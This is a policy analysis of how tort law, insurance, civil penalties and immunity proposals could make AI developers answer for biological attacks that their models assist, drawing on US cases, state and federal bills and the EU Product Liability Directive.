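In the United States, these claims would fall under tort law, which requires people who wrongfully injure others to compensate them. It applies to AI without new legislation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball calls tort liability "ambient" because it exists in the background unless a law says otherwise. It is uncertain how courts would apply it to a biological attack. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, explains the general principles to developers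 whose models could cause large-scale harm. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has been working on principles for AI cases since October 2024.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. Releasing a model without the biological tests that similar companies run could count as failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability applies to businesses that sell defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but under one common test courts decide whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, which is close to deciding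 whether the manufacturer was careless.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the best general basis for claims against AI developers. His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model enables but collect only part of the benefit. A model that teaches programming well will occasionally teach a future hacker, and a developer that had to pay for the harm every such hacker caused might stop its model from teaching programming to anyone. The same applies to a model that explains cell culture to biology students.

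A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for exceptionally dangerous abilities, and Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens would plausibly qualify. But American courts have generally not extended the rule for abnormally dangerous activities from people who use a dangerous thing to people who supply it. A leading summary of tort law also excludes activities in common use, so the rule could stop applying once dangerous models became widespread. A legislature could remove both obstacles.

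Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, prefers strict liability because victims may be unable to prove negligence. In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that if nobody could have predicted a model's behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a company may be negligent to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is convincing for a company whose own tests revealed a biological danger, but less so for a university group that had no means of testing.

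Product liability has a different gap because it covers only sales and other commercial distribution. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. But as Ramakrishnan points out, product liability would not cover a thief's use of stolen weights, a company's internal use of a model, or probably a free release with no commercial motive. Many university models in biology are released this way. Negligence can cover all three situations.

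### Proving that the model made a difference

A victim also has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is difficult because an attacker might have succeeded anyway. In cases about toxic substances, some courts have looked for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk, since more than half of the illnesses among exposed people would then be due to the exposure.

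The uplift experiments allow a rough version of this calculation. If a model makes success R times as likely, about 1 − 1/R of its users' successes would not have happened without it. The laboratory trial's best estimate of R was 1.4, which gives 29%. That is too low to prove causation by statistics alone, though the top of the trial's range gives 62%. The study of computer-based tasks found a ratio of about 3.5, which gives roughly 71%. A claim that a model helped with planning might therefore succeed even if a claim that it helped with laboratory work failed.

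These are averages for volunteers, and a record of what the attacker asked would be much better evidence. The developer of a hosted model may have such a record, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be nothing to show which model it was. Ramakrishnan warns that this lack of evidence rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets the reward, because an unjustified open release is itself evidence of carelessness, but strict liability does not, because the developer's reasons for the release are irrelevant.

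Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a particular kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury could infer that the negligence had caused it. A court could reason similarly about a developer that skipped its biological tests. In litigation over DES, a drug that many companies made, courts let victims who could not identify the manufacturer recover damages from companies in proportion to their market share. Market-share liability would suit AI less well, because different companies' DES was essentially the same drug, while AI models vary greatly in how much they can help an attacker.

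### The attacker's crime, public information and altered models

Even if the model made a difference, a court may decide that the attacker's crime relieves the developer of liability. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold warns that existing law may excuse developers for this reason, or because someone has altered the model. He recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, among other harms, because victims could otherwise sue only attackers with little money.

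One of the closest precedents is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about the 2001 anthrax letters in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan also cites a general rule that another person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that fails to protect the weights of a dangerous model is in a similar position to the holder of the anthrax. The law is less clear for a company that offers its model to the public, since courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. A DNA seller that ships a dangerous order without checking it is closer to the holder of the anthrax, because it supplies the material itself.

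Developers could also argue that the attacker could have found the same information in a library, in which case the model may have made no difference. Holding developers liable for what a model says also raises a free-speech problem. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. These arguments are strongest for a chatbot that repeats a textbook. They are weaker for one that diagnoses a particular failed experiment, and weaker still for an agent that runs a design tool.

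Responsibility for an altered model depends partly on what its developer could foresee. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly adapts a company's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would not hold the company liable unless it had reason to expect the carelessness. Evo was quickly retrained on human-virus data, so anyone who publishes a similar biological model would struggle to call such retraining unforeseeable. Foreseeability alone would not make publication negligent, because a court would also have to consider the benefits to medicine.

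### Compensation and civil penalties

Damages compensate victims, whereas a civil penalty usually goes to the state, which can impose it even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 uses civil penalties, which the Attorney General can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025). If a company hid a biological test result and an attack followed, the penalty would punish the concealment, but victims would need to bring a separate negligence case to seek compensation. The concealed result could be important evidence in that case.

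SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from a biological weapon. This was a standard of care rather than strict liability for everything a model enabled. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat, the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. SB 53 kept the idea of publishing safety plans but dropped the general duty of care.

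### When the developer cannot pay

Liability encourages care only if the developer has enough to lose. Suppose releasing a biological model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves the probability would save society an expected $500,000, so it would be worth taking.

Suppose a $100,000 precaution would halve a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. A firm that can pay the full $10 billion would reduce its expected liability by $500,000, five times the cost of the precaution. A laboratory with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, however great the harm. Its expected loss is only $500, and the precaution would reduce that by $250, so the laboratory has no financial reason to spend $100,000.

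Now suppose the harm is $1 trillion, at the same probability. A firm with $100 billion in assets can pay only a tenth of it, so even a very large firm would undervalue the precaution:

| | Laboratory with $5 million, $10 billion harm | Firm able to pay in full, $10 billion harm | Firm with $100 billion, $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's expected saving from the precaution | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |
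| Developer's saving under strict liability | $250 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Developer's saving under negligence, if the precaution amounts to reasonable care | $500 | $1 million | $10 million |

The savings are larger under negligence because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if an attack happens. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a firm facing ruin. Under strict liability, a $5 trillion harm costs the firm no more than a $1 trillion harm, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, taking more care may save it. But neither rule helps much with the laboratory. In the $10 billion example, a developer needs about $2 billion in assets before the precaution pays for itself under strict liability, or $1 billion under negligence.

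These thresholds depend on invented figures, and developers also care about their reputations and about not killing people. Still, the example shows that liability works best on the rich companies that a developer-based rule already covers. A fine for skipping a required test could influence the laboratory far more than liability does. If the fine were $1 million and officials had a one-in-five chance of noticing, skipping the test would cost an expected $200,000, twice the price of the precaution.

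Ramakrishnan warns that a developer awaiting a judgment that would bankrupt it might take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil wants courts to be more willing to award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Larger awards in smaller cases could give developers more reason to be careful, but a biological catastrophe may happen without any smaller cases before it. Using an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen et al. find that regulation can limit extreme risks better than liability can.

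### Insurance and other people who could pay

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. This would give victims a solvent company to claim from, and an insurer might charge less for safer models. But the cover would have to be very large to change the laboratory's decision. If the risk in the same example lasted a year, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $1,000, and the precaution would reduce it by only $500. The cover would have to reach $2 billion before the saving matched the precaution's $100,000 cost.

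Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price, because no AI-assisted biological catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about the probability. Ramakrishnan notes that the risks of a general-purpose model are particularly hard to insure because it has so many possible uses. A narrow biological model is easier to assess because it has fewer uses, but its developer may be less able to afford the premium. The American nuclear industry provides one example of how to share the cost. Operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common pool, while federal law limits their total liability.

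The law could also make a university liable for harm caused by its laboratories, or a funder liable for harm caused by the projects it supports. Employers are already liable in many cases for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A university with several billion dollars would have a reason to pay for the precaution in the example, and it already has committees that supervise risky research. However, state universities may be able to claim immunity, and some small developers are not backed by a wealthy institution. Funders could require precautions as a condition of a grant, which would not require proving anything in court.

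The remedies suit the two options differently:

| Remedy | Option it fits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for large developers | Developer-based rule | They have money, records and control over hosted models | Misses small laboratories |
| Compulsory insurance | Either | Money remains available if the developer fails | Affordable cover may be tiny compared with the harm |
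| University or funder responsibility | Field-specific safeguard | Uses institutions that already supervise research | May discourage harmless work |
| Duties on DNA suppliers | Field-specific safeguard | An order leaves a record, whichever model the attacker used | Misses attacks that need no order |
| Public compensation fund | Either | Victims need not prove fault | Does little to deter carelessness unless developers pay according to risk |

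*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation on harm from AI agents, includes a compensation fund among its three approaches. A fund is probably the most realistic way to compensate the victims of a large outbreak, because they could not wait years for a court to decide which model the attacker used. Governments would still need other rules to prevent such an attack.

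### Open science and the EU directive

A university that publishes a free model bears the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other scientists. Ramakrishnan points to medicine, where fear of liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market. Academic groups might similarly stop releasing models that would help develop treatments.

Liability could still deter the poor laboratory from publishing, even though its expected loss is only $500, because defending even a weak lawsuit costs money and the university's lawyers may have a say in the release. They could find it cheaper to block a model than to make it safer, since the university earns nothing from giving it away. Making universities fully responsible could therefore encourage more care but also discourage open science. *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* (Anderson, Epstein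 and colleagues, 2026) finds that little is known about the incentives liability creates in the life sciences or whether they change behaviour, so there is no firm evidence for either effect.

Lawmakers could limit the damage by applying special duties only to models trained on sensitive pathogen data or designed for a capability of concern. Scientists would then learn from a required review what reasonable care involves. Completing the review honestly would give a group good evidence for its defence that it would otherwise lack.

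The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts some free software. Victims do not have to prove negligence. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but a court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, which would help victims of a deliberate attack.

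The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's free protein model would normally be exempt, while a company that built the same model into a commercial product could be liable for its defects. This exclusion protects open science, but it also means that the directive does not cover many of the models that current AI laws leave out. Victims could still sue under national negligence law. According to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's biological advice falls outside the directive. That argument would be harder to make for software that designs proteins.

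### Should compliance protect a developer?

A company that follows every safety rule may still face a lawsuit after an attack. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify developers that choose to join, and that certified developers be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. This protection would give companies a reason to accept outside oversight and a clearer idea of what the law requires. But misuse is the main danger in biology, so victims would lose tort claims against certified developers in the cases where they were most likely to need them.

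An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers weaker protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate from an approved body when the injury occurred. The victim could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of carelessness. SB 813 became law in September 2026, but the Legislature's summary of the final version does not include this presumption. The law requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for choosing and regulating independent organisations that assess AI risks. A certificate may still help persuade a jury that a developer was careful, but the jury decides how much weight to give it.

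OpenAI has backed much stronger protection for developers in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reports that a bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if AI had materially helped someone create a biological weapon. A developer would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026), so a merely negligent developer could avoid liability. Because of the threshold, a developer might also have to compensate 90 seriously injured people but owe nothing if the same attack seriously injured 100.

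Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic says in its June 2026 framework that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself confer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law, and that Congress should leave victims' ordinary state-law claims intact. The framework would therefore rule out even the rebuttable presumption in the early version of SB 813.

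Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers conditional immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, in return for disclosures about the models. The RISE Act has little bearing on misuse by an attacker. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would leave states' general laws in place, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive it. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, included AI liability rules in its proposals to the new Congress.

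The strongest argument for some protection from liability is that developers can be penalised for looking honestly for risks. A developer that tests its model and finds a biological danger creates evidence that victims could later use against it, and may face punitive damages if it releases the model anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that immunity could, in principle, encourage companies to be fully open. But broad immunity also removes a reason to fix what the tests find. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggest narrower protection through legal safe harbours for researchers, alongside well-designed disclosure programmes.

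Ramakrishnan would consider increasing developers' liability instead of shielding them from it. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators, and after a catastrophe its directors could be personally liable. Personal liability would hold directors responsible even if the company went bankrupt, though it would be harsh on the head of a small academic laboratory. He doubts these changes would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, arguing that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks the law must also require frontier developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt, and must give independent experts the power to check that they do.
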